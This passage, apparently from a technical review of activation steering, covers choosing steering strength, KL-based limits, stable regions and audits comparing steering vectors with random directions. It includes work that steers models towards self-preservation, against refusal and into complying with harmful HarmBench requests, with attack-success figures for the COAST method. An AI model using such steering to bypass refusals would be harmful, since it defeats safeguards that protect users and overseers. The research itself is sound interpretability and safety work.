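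The experiments used three Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion, two Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion, and two Mamba models with 130 million. Mamba is not a transformer, so the experiments covered more than one architecture. They ran each model on 120 inputs, using steering directions from seven methods and random directions as a baseline.

For each direction and input, the post compares the predicted radius with a measured one, the largest strength at which the linear approximation still held. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across the models, counting only cases where the measurement could resolve a radius. This doesn't show that the predicted values are right, since predictions that were always three times too small would have the same correlation.

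At a strength of 1, which the post treats as the usual choice, the linear approximation failed on most inputs. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the failure rate ranged from 52% to 100%, with a median of 92%. In the data from all eight models, the median was 89.2% and the minimum was 38.8%. A strength of 1 means a different distance for each method because the vectors differ in length. The ratio of strength to radius is easier to compare because doubling a vector's length halves its radius.

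A second check used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing an activation by multiplying the change by the gradient, without running the altered model. In three model families, this estimate captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect.

Both results are consistent with an accurate Jacobian. In the two-token example, the logits respond exactly linearly, but the softmax makes the loss nonlinear within about one unit. The Fisher formula includes that effect to second order, so it can still work at strengths where a linear estimate of the loss fails.

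Estimates of higher derivatives can also be unreliable. The post leaves out RWKV-7, another non-transformer model, because its estimates of b and c were about 1,000 times larger than expected. The suspected cause is how the model's software kernel handles derivatives. On Gemma, using all three derivatives predicted the measured radius better than using the slope alone, but there were too few samples to confirm this on Pythia and Mamba.

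### The radius as a rule for choosing strength

The post also reports an attempt to use the radius to set the steering strength on SAEBench-Unlearning, a benchmark that requires removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its general capability above a set floor. The standard method steers along ten directions at a fixed strength. That strength was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance tested and 53.7 times at the tightest, yet it removed the knowledge and kept capability above the floor. The next higher fixed strength, 25 to 430 times the radius depending on the tolerance, reduced capability below the floor.

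At every tolerance, replacing the fixed strength with the radius removed less of the dangerous knowledge and also pushed capability below the floor. By the post's own account, its method is a strictly worse way to choose strength here than existing practice.

The radius limits how nonlinear the change in loss is, but a linear change can still be large. Suppose the slope is 2, the curvature is 1 and the third derivative is zero. The radius is then 2, and steering at that strength raises the loss by 6 nats. With a slope of 0.02 and the same curvature, the radius is 0.02 and the loss barely changes. A rule that steers each input at its own radius pushes hardest where the loss is steep relative to its curvature. This could explain why a generally weaker push did more harm, although the post does not give the strengths used on individual inputs.

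The rule did better in a test on persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with 15 prompts for each trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge, preferred the radius-based version to the strongest fixed setting on both effect and coherence in 37 of 45 cases. The count was 21 with Mistral-7B as the judge and 29 when the steered Qwen model judged its own outputs. Weaker fixed strengths might have done as well as the rule, since this comparison was with the strongest.

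### How average loss grows with strength

A loss that changes linearly on single inputs can change quadratically on average. Steering makes the actual next token more likely on some inputs and less likely on others, and these slopes cancel if the model's probabilities match how often each token really occurs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for a simplified model that has fitted its training data perfectly. They build the steering vector from a difference in means, so strength α raises the logit of token z by αM(z). Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that do not. For small α, the increase in average loss is

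½α² × Var(M)

where the variance uses the model's original probabilities and is averaged over contexts. This is the variance form of the quadratic estimate. The two agree because the extra loss of a perfectly fitted model is exactly the KL divergence from its original predictions.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance, which is true of average loss on the training text when the model fits that text perfectly. But a real model's probabilities are slightly off, and the slopes need not cancel on a particular task, so small improvements are possible, like those *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found at low strengths.

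At very high strengths, the quadratic growth stops because every layer of a transformer normalises its input. The later layers therefore add a bounded amount to the residual stream, while the steering vector's contribution keeps growing. Eventually the residual stream points almost entirely along the steering vector. The final normalisation removes the stream's length, so the model makes the same predictions whatever the prompt, and the loss levels off.

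A small example shows how wrong the estimate can then be. The activation starts at (1, 0). The model divides it by its length, then computes the logit gap as 2.2 times the first entry of the result minus 3 times the second. The more likely token starts with a probability of 90%. Steering adds α to the activation's second entry.

| Strength α | Probability of the likely token | Quadratic estimate (nats) | True KL (nats) |
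|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.869 | 0.0040 | 0.0047 |
| 1 | 0.362 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 40 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 4,040 | 2.4 |

The estimate is 36% too low at a strength of 1 and 18 times too high at a strength of 10. It is correct by coincidence at some strength in between, so a match at a single strength is weak evidence that the expansion is valid.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, towards 12 concepts including joy, evil and medicine, and measured loss on a million tokens of web text. As the theory predicts, loss plotted against steering strength was U-shaped around zero and flat at large strengths of either sign. MMLU accuracy also fell as they steered more strongly towards "evil". This supports a link between average loss and capability as one vector gets stronger, but it doesn't show that loss can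 rank different vectors by how much they harm capability.

In the simplified model, the probability of most individual tokens rises with intervention strength, peaks and then falls, and tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. The same peaks appeared in the real models. A token can therefore gain probability at low strength but end up less likely than it started at high strength, and its derivative at zero strength would not show the later fall.

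Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a steering strength by finding the point where the output degenerates, then searching below that point for the strength that best brings out the concept while keeping the loss within a limit. This requires running the steered model, which a Fisher estimate was supposed to avoid.

### Stable regions

The later layers can also respond abruptly at intermediate strengths. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early-layer activations of GPT-2 Small in random directions while keeping their length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees when the starting activations came from real text, but it rose immediately when they were random points with the same mean and covariance.

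In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between the activations of two real prompts. They recorded each prompt's activation at the last token after the first layer, replaced the first prompt's activation with mixtures of the two in 50 evenly spaced proportions, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the final-layer activation hardly moved at first, jumped partway through, and then hardly moved again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", it changed almost linearly.

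Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions, where the model treats different activations as nearly the same input. They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma.

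A derivative measured well inside a region may not predict the jump in KL divergence at the region's boundary. Suppose the divergence is 0.001 nats after moving 10% of the way to another prompt's activation. Quadratic growth would put it at 0.036 nats at 60%, but by then the model may already be making the other prompt's predictions, with a divergence of several nats.

Flat KL curves alone are poor evidence for stable regions, however, because KL divergence always starts with zero slope. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a step-like KL curve even when they changed the activation just before the unembedding, where no later layers could create a stable region. They recommend measuring the distance between final-layer activations instead.

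By that measure, the curve in GPT-2 Small began as a sloping line. Between one real activation and another, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value for the first 30% of the path on average, and was steepest at about 52%. So at this early layer, the response grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change for a substantial distance, then much faster than the initial slope would predict.

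Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the jumps to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. When they held the output of these blocks fixed along the path, the pattern disappeared, while fixing the attention output made little difference. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks, computed at each step, also spiked in size at the jump. Each additional layer between the change and the measurement made the stable stretches flatter and the jump sharper. A version of the model without layer normalisation behaved almost identically.

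The spike is a reason to recalculate derivatives along the path. FishBack calculated the Jacobian only once per context on the 8-billion-parameter models, so it could not detect a jump further along. The risk of missing a jump is probably greatest for interventions in early layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother transition after layer 7 than after layer 1, although there was still a clear jump after layer 7.

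### The shape of a region's edge

Stable regions could also affect which direction looks least damaging. Under a quadratic estimate, all changes in a plane that cause equal damage lie on an ellipse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by steering along two directions and mixtures of them. For each mixture, they found the smallest change that pushed the response past a threshold. They scaled the two directions so that each reached the threshold at a value of 1 on its own, and fitted the mixtures with

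xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

A quadratic form with no interaction between the directions gives p = 2. A larger p means a mixture needs a stronger push than the quadratic form predicts. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, which does show plateaus in this later study.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, as in CAA | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
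| MELBO (found by maximising the later response) | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |

The fourth row is the strictest control because its directions are constructed the same way as contrastive ones but without a shared concept. The result for contrastive directions held in five other models and when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response as KL divergence.

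The departure from an ellipse is consistent but small. With the median contrastive value of 2.30, an equal mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5% stronger than a quadratic form predicts. A quadratic form with an interaction of about −0.09 between the scaled directions would produce the same bulge for a single pair, though it is not obvious why unrelated concepts would all interact negatively. By comparison, sensitivity measured in KL divergence differed by a factor of up to about 70 between individual directions, and a quadratic form can represent such differences. The shape of the edge therefore seems a minor source of error when choosing a direction. Predicting where the edge lies is harder because it depends on strength as well as direction.

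### Setting steering strength from a KL limit

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derive a steering strength from a limit on KL divergence. They steer reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, towards shorter solutions. For each of 50 questions, they took the difference in last-token activations between the model's own solution and a concise one written by GPT-4o. They averaged these differences and added the resulting vector at every generated token.

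The calculation needs two quantities. For a steering vector s of length one, d is the length of Js, the rate at which the logits change along s. The constant L limits how fast the Jacobian itself changes as the activation moves. At strength α, the logits then move by at most αd + ½Lα². KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared length of the logit change, the same bound as in the analysis of MISVO, so

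KL(p‖p′) ≤ ¼(αd + ½Lα²)²

Setting the right-hand side to a limit K and solving for α gives

α = (√(d² + 4L√K) − d) / L

Azizi and colleagues use a longer derivation. They expand the square, drop its last term and apply a safety factor, which gives a similar value unless the curvature is large. They set K to 0.001 nats. They compute d with one Jacobian–vector product at each of 50 calibration activations, and L with one second-derivative calculation.

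| Model | Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, steered | Tokens, original | Tokens, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 3,984 | 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.6% | 88.6% | 1,080 | 536 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | MATH500 | 89.2% | 89.2% | 3,554 | 2,353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.3% | 2,610 | 850 |
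| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 4,508 | 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5% | 96.4% | 1,530 | 830 |

Solutions became 34% to 67% shorter with no detectable loss of accuracy. The largest change in accuracy, on MATH500 with QwQ-32B, was two questions out of 500. Both tests cover mathematics, as do the examples used to build the steering vector, so they don't measure damage to unrelated skills.

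Azizi and colleagues also varied the strength on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy held up at first, then fell substantially as the strength approached 0.5. The decline began close to their chosen strength of 0.275, and they take this as support for the theory. But the match depends on the choice of K, and the derivation provides no basis for choosing 0.001 nats over 0.003. If curvature is small, α grows with the square root of K, so a limit of 0.003 nats would have allowed a strength of about 0.48, near the top of the tested range.

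The KL divergence probably also exceeded the limit. A bound of 0.001 nats allows a logit change of length at most 0.063, which can change any token's probability by at most about 9% of its value. Changes that small at each step seem unlikely to shorten solutions by 61%. One possible explanation is that the bound covers only the direct effect of steering at one position, while each new token also attends to hundreds of earlier positions where the developer has already added the vector.

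The estimates of d and L weaken the guarantee further. Azizi and colleagues use the median d, so half the calibration activations respond more strongly than the bound allows for. They measure L only at the starting activation, but the bound is valid only with the largest L along the whole path, and their measurement would miss a jump at the edge of a stable region. But the bound can also be far too conservative with a full vocabulary, as it was for MISVO. The Fisher estimate avoids that problem and gives α = √(2K / sᵀGs), but it omits the curvature of the later layers.

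Azizi and colleagues do not report the measured KL divergence. Running the steered and unsteered models on the 50 calibration examples would be enough to measure it. If the steered run added the vector at every earlier position of each solution, the measurement would also include the effects that the bound leaves out.

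## Equal KL, unequal damage: audits of steering vectors

A KL limit allows every intervention below it, which makes sense only if interventions with the same KL do about the same harm. If they don't, even a perfect estimate of KL would be an incomplete measure of collateral damage. Two audits from 2026 provide evidence on this by comparing steering vectors with random directions that produce the same off-target KL.

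### What a fixed KL leaves open

Let s be any score that depends on the model's output, such as the log-odds of a correct answer, and let g be the vector of rates at which s changes with each entry of the activation. A small vector v then changes the score by gᵀv. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, combine this with the quadratic estimate. If a developer scales v until its estimated KL equals κ, the score changes by

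Δs ≈ √(2κ) · gᵀv / √(vᵀGv)

Fixing the KL sets only the factor √(2κ) in the change in score, and the rest depends on how well v lines up with g. In the earlier example where G is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, the vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.3) both have an estimated KL of 0.045 nats. A score that depends only on the second entry of the activation doesn't change under the first vector, but under the second it changes by 0.3 times its slope in that entry. Reversing a vector flips the sign of the change in score and leaves the estimated KL the same.

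*DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) proves that an intervention can change the average of a capability score by at most σ√(2·KL), where σ reflects how widely the score varies. For accuracy, σ is at most ½, so a KL of 0.1 nats allows a change of up to 22 percentage points and a KL of 0.001 nats allows up to 2.2 points. The bound applies to KL measured over the model's whole answer to the benchmark's own questions, but developers usually measure off-target KL on other prompts. The bound also doesn't predict how far below it the change from a particular intervention will be.

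### How far CAA can go within a capability limit

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how strongly CAA can steer a model before the model loses too much capability. The tests used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, self-preservation, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. The behaviour score is the probability the model gives to whichever of two possible answers shows the behaviour.

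For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering had the largest effect, then tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in both directions. A strength of 1 adds a vector with the same length as the average CAA vector at that layer. At each strength, Raj measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday event). Raj accepted a strength if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this change stayed within the permitted loss on all three benchmarks. Raj then took the accepted strength with the largest behavioural effect and tested it, unchanged, on new questions.

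| Permitted loss | Cases with an acceptable, useful strength (of 56) | Passed both the behaviour and capability tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

In 32 of the 56 cases, no tested strength was both acceptable and useful with a limit of 1 point. Some of these rejections probably reflect noise, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changes 6% of the answers to 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses, the confidence interval still extends more than 1 point below zero.

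The models ranked differently at different limits. At a limit of 1 point, Mistral passed on new questions in 4 of 5 cases and Llama 2 in none of 3. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, 12 of 14. MMLU often limited the steering strength on Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag often limited it on the other three models.

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two tasks that the limit did not cover. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, rose by 6.6%, or about 0.064 nats of extra loss per token. The drop on GSM8K may be larger because the model has to write out a solution, so small changes can accumulate over many tokens.

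Longer steering vectors generally did more damage. To compare models, Raj divided the length of the added vector by the typical length of the residual stream. This relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the extra loss on WikiText-2 over all cases, and the correlation within individual models ranged from 0.56 on Llama 2 to 0.91 on Llama 3.1. It predicted the drop in accuracy on GSM8K math problems less well, with a rank correlation of 0.57 overall and close to 0.5 within each model.

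### Random directions with the same off-target KL

The settings from all three limits gave 109 distinct operating points, each a combination of model, behaviour, layer and strength. At each point, Raj compared the CAA vector with 20 random directions that caused the same off-target KL.

To match the random directions to the CAA vector, Raj took 48 prompts, eight from each of the six behaviours that the vector was not meant to change. The off-target KL is the average divergence of the next-token distribution on these prompts, measured where the model gives its answer. Raj scaled each random direction to bring its KL within 10% of the CAA vector's, and this succeeded for 94.7% of them.

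| Model | Operating points | Mean behavioural gain, CAA | Mean behavioural gain, KL-matched random | Points where CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23 | 0.168 | 0.014 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 | 32 | 0.088 | 0.000 | 84% |
| Mistral | 30 | 0.163 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 | 24 | 0.081 | 0.001 | 83% |

Over all 109 points, CAA raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the matched random directions had an average effect close to zero. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so their effects tend to cancel in the average even when each one is large. The last column is better evidence because it compares CAA with the strongest random directions at the same point. CAA exceeded nearly all of them at 92 of the 109 points.

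Two interventions with equal off-target KL can therefore have very different effects on a particular behaviour. In this experiment, though, that behaviour was the one the developer wanted to change. Raj did not test the matched random directions on MMLU, GSM8K or any other benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether they reduce capability more or less than CAA does.

### 960 directions at one KL value

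Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison with many more directions on one model. They preregistered the tests and pass marks for their main audit. The audit applied a CAA vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic at layer 28. The score was the gap in logits between the desired and undesired answers to 128 questions.

They scaled every direction until it caused an off-target KL of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on a separate set of neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens. Only these prompts determined the strength. The 960 comparison directions came in equal numbers from three sources:

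- random directions in the whole activation space
- random combinations of the eight directions in which the activations vary most
- the CAA calculation repeated after randomly swapping the two texts within each pair.

Luo and colleagues later calculated the cosine similarity between each direction and the CAA vector. The table groups the directions by this similarity. All of them have about the same off-target KL.

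| Mean cosine with the CAA vector | Number of directions | Mean change in the logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 |
| 0.00 | 374 | +1.23 |
| 0.30 | 82 | +3.07 |
| 0.69 | 55 | +3.84 |
| 0.90 | 26 | +4.13 |
| 1.00 (CAA) | 1 | +4.23 |

A developer could not tell from the KL whether one of these directions makes the model more or less sycophantic. The table also shows that a direction can have most of the CAA vector's effect without being close to it. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to that vector (an angle of more than 70 degrees) achieved 73% of its effect.

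The fully random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of CAA's effect. If the score responded linearly, opposite directions would cancel and this average would be close to zero. The first-order formula for Δs is therefore inaccurate at this KL. In separate tests, Luo and colleagues found that KL grew with the square of the steering strength, as the quadratic estimate predicts, but the change in score per unit of √κ varied.

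The CAA vector had a larger mean effect than all 320 fully random directions and all 320 from the eight-dimensional subspace. Four directions from the swapped pairs had a larger effect than CAA, which gave an adjusted p-value of 0.016, above the preregistered threshold of 0.01. These four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the CAA vector. Random swapping often leaves much of the original vector intact, and a quarter of the swapped directions had a cosine above 0.5. Because the four directions are so similar to the CAA vector, their larger effects are only weak evidence that the vector's effect is unrelated to sycophancy.

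### The worst-affected questions

The audit also separately tested the questions on which steering worked worst. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that some examples respond strongly to a steering vector while others don't respond or move the wrong way, so there was reason to expect a problem. Luo and colleagues ranked the 128 questions by their change in score and took the seventh lowest, close to the fifth percentile. To pass this "protected tail" test, CAA's value had to be significantly higher than those of the comparison directions.

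CAA's value was −1.50, although its mean was +4.23. So on at least seven questions, steering moved the logit gap by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, cutting the odds of the desired answer by a factor of at least 4.5. CAA did not do significantly better than any of the three groups of directions (adjusted p-values of 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794). The unadjusted p-values imply that 310 of the 320 fully random directions, 139 of those from the subspace and 84 of the swapped ones did at least as well as CAA on this measure.

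At the same off-target KL, CAA therefore had a much better average than the random directions but usually a worse tail than the fully random ones. This may be partly because CAA affected the answers more strongly overall, which also made its errors larger. Luo and colleagues don't know how large an improvement the tail test could have detected, so they treat the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence that the vector has no specific effect. The test also uses questions about the target behaviour, so it does not measure the worst damage to unrelated abilities.

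An average KL can hide a similar difference. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions and always gives the correct option a probability of 0.9. Intervention A causes a KL of 0.02 nats on every question. Intervention B causes 0.5 nats on four questions and leaves the other 96 unchanged, so its average is also 0.02 nats. Both interventions lower the probability of the correct option on the questions they affect.

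| | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL (nats) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Mean KL on the five worst questions | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the correct option where affected | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 4 |
| Mean quadratic estimate (nats) | 0.017 | 0.011 |

The quadratic estimate ranks B as less damaging because it underestimates large shifts against a likely answer more than small ones. But concentrated damage isn't always worse. If ten of the questions had started with a probability of 0.51 on the correct option, A would have changed all ten answers, while B could still have changed at most four.

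A developer can look for concentrated damage with almost no extra computation, since a program already computes the quadratic estimate for each prompt before averaging. But some summary statistics miss this damage. The 95th percentile of KL is zero for intervention B, because B affects only 4% of the questions. Similarly, six of Luo and colleagues' 128 questions could get much worse without changing the seventh-lowest value.

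Raj's tests on open-ended prompts include a case of concentrated damage. Under the 3-point limit, some steered responses were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. This affected 12 of 288 sets of responses, all from Llama 3.1. Seven came from steering against refusal and five from steering towards hallucination, each tested on 24 prompts. The failure rate was about 4% overall but 29% for steering against refusal, the worst intervention.

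### DeepSeek and the tests that passed

A failed test means little if no steering vector could pass it, so Luo and colleagues ran four further experiments on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. One type of vector made the models continue English text in French, and the other reduced toxic language. Each experiment used 512 test items and 999 comparison directions of each type. In these experiments, the tail value is the 26th lowest change.

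| Model and target | Mean change | Tail value | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B, detoxification | 1.12 | −0.285 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, French | 1.23 | 0.534 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, detoxification | 2.65 | 0.611 | Yes |

The tail test can therefore be passed, and both DeepSeek vectors passed it. But the comparison with swapped pairs assumes that, without a real effect, either text in a pair was equally likely to come first. None of the three passes holds if that assumption is slightly wrong.

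The results for sycophancy on DeepSeek were less clear. On a new set of statements to check, the DeepSeek vector failed the tests for both the logit gap and accuracy. Luo and colleagues also asked each model about 64 science facts in two versions, one where the user suggested a wrong answer and one where the user was right. Under both scoring methods, steering DeepSeek raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong but lowered it when the user was right. A test with only mistaken users would have missed this damage. Luo and colleagues suggest that the vector may make the model oppose the user even when the user is right.

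Three human raters then judged the models' free responses to the same facts. Steered DeepSeek gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong. It did not become less accurate when the user was right, despite the lower scores on those questions. For Qwen, the gain when the user was wrong was 1.6 points, or one fact out of 64.

### Matching every prompt instead of the average

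Both audits match the average KL over a set of prompts. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also matches KL on each prompt separately. The study used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few feature directions. Different ways of calculating the weights produce different activation changes from the same features. Zhang and colleagues used these changes to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are", then compared how much each one shifted the gap between the two words' logits.

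On 304 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the effects of two versions of the intervention with the same total length differed by 0.181 logits on average. Matching their KL on each prompt reduced this difference to 0.021 logits. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues also constructed vectors that differed more from the original. They could match KL on 478 of 504 prompts, and doing so reduced the average difference on those prompts from 0.752 to 0.028 logits.

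Using a single strength for all prompts worked much less well. When Zhang and colleagues chose that strength by matching the average KL on other prompts, the difference on Gemma-2-9B fell only from 0.876 to 0.704 logits, and it grew on 216 of 346 prompts. Interventions with equal KL can therefore have nearly equal effects, but mainly when their KL matches on every prompt and they aim at the same change.

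The full KL also includes the two answer words, so matching it partly matches the effect that the experiment measures. Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure after removing those words and rescaling the remaining probabilities, which gives a kind of off-target KL that measures changes to the rest of the vocabulary. For "is" and "are", the interventions still had similar effects on the answer. For "himself" and "herself", matching this KL on Gemma-2-2B made the effects less similar than they were without matching.

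### Benchmark loss at matched KL

Neither Raj nor Luo and colleagues compared benchmark losses between interventions with the same off-target KL. Raj measured benchmarks for CAA but not for the matched random directions, and Luo and colleagues measured no general capability benchmark. Their results show that off-target KL does not determine an intervention's effect on a chosen behaviour, but they don't show how much capability loss varies at a fixed KL.

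Steering vectors with the same KL could in principle cause very different amounts of damage, since the formula for Δs applies to a mathematics score as well as to sycophancy. Felicio's comparison of two pruning methods at equal KL showed large variation of this kind. The variation could be much smaller for steering. Most directions may have little to do with any particular skill, so vectors with the same KL might all cause a similar, general loss. Wu and colleagues found a trend between KL and benchmark scores when they rescaled neurons, but it would fit either possibility.

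*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) comes close to the missing equal-KL comparison, but it uses vectors of equal length instead. It steered a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model towards trusting a supplied passage over its memory. At a strength of 20, the steering vector caused a KL of 0.076 nats, and a random vector of the same length caused 0.041. Steering lowered MMLU accuracy from 42.3% to 40.0% and ARC accuracy from 75.4% to 75.2%, and the random vector had comparable effects. The steering vector therefore did no visible extra damage despite causing almost twice the KL, but with 1,000 questions per benchmark, changes this small could be due to chance.

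*Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that steering methods ranked differently on different measures of side effects, so two vectors with equal KL might tie on one benchmark and differ on another. Damage can also depend on the language of the prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with a difference in means lowered the relevance of answers by 0.27 on a two-point scale in English, but by 0.61 on average in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, although the effect on the target concept was almost the same. An off-target KL measured only on English prompts could miss that difference.

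Raj's setup already has most of what a direct test needs. Running the three held-out benchmarks on one KL-matched random direction at each of the 109 points would take about 455,000 answers, and would show whether learned steering vectors reduce capability more than random changes of equal KL. But a developer could not use a random direction instead, because it does not produce the desired behaviour. A more useful test would be to scale vectors built by different methods to the same effect on the target behaviour, then compare pairs whose off-target KL is also equal. Any consistent difference in how much their benchmark scores fall would be damage that even an exact KL measurement could not predict.

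## Predicting side effects from activation statistics and feature properties

Some predictors of collateral damage use information other than the pullback Fisher matrix G, such as which activations the model usually produces or how a steered feature relates to its neighbours.

### A cost based on typical activations

Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage more narrowly, as the average squared change along non-target feature directions f, and look for the change v that minimizes it. This damage equals vᵀE[ffᵀ]v, where E denotes an average.

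No one has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues use activations instead. If an activation h is a weighted sum of features, the second-moment matrix

C = E[hhᵀ]

contains every feature, weighted by how often and how strongly it appears, plus terms for features that appear together. The cost of a change is then

vᵀCv = E[(hᵀv)²]

This is the average squared inner product between the change and an ordinary activation. It is larger for changes along directions where activations are usually large, and smaller along directions where they are usually small. For a fixed shift along the target direction d, the change that minimizes it is proportional to C⁻¹d. FishBack's solution has the same form, with G in place of C.

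Their method, COAST (Collateral-damage Minimizing Activation Steering), also keeps the length of the activation constant. It processes each activation in four steps:

1. Scale the activation to length one.
2. Rotate it in the plane containing d until its cosine with d reaches a target value. This step alone is an existing method called Slerp.
3. Take one gradient step that lowers the cost while keeping the length and the cosine fixed.
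4. Restore the original length.

The target is a steering setting between −1 and 1, multiplied by the absolute value of the activation's current cosine with d. COAST can therefore weaken or reverse an activation's alignment with d but never increase the magnitude of that alignment, and it barely changes tokens unrelated to d.

### COAST against vector addition and rotation

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. They estimated C from 100,000 tokens of web text and took d from the difference between harmful and harmless instructions. They aimed to make the models comply with harmful requests from HarmBench, and measured capability on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag.

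On Gemma-2-9B, vector addition lowered accuracy by 10% to 20% when 30% to 40% of attacks succeeded. Across the models, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than vector addition's at the same attack success rate.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of C, because vector addition also changes the length of the activation and applies the same push to every token. Slerp is a better control, since it differs from COAST only in the gradient step. The table averages results over the full range of steering settings.

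| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

COAST and Slerp perform almost equally well, so most of COAST's advantage over vector addition probably comes from preserving length and adapting to each token. C may add so little partly because COAST takes only one gradient step. Nguyen and colleagues scale C so that its largest eigenvalue is 1 and use a step size of 0.3. If the constraints are ignored, this step removes 60% of the change along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, but only 0.6% along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01. COAST therefore stays close to Slerp in all but a few directions. An exact solution exists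 and might differ more from Slerp, but they use the single step because it is faster.

They also compared vᵀCv with benchmark accuracy on Qwen2.5-14B, using vector addition and COAST at many strengths. The correlation was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But stronger steering raises vᵀCv and lowers accuracy, so nearly any measure of an intervention's size would correlate with accuracy in this test. They do not report the correlation for plain vector length, or for interventions of equal strength.

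### When typical activations and output sensitivity disagree

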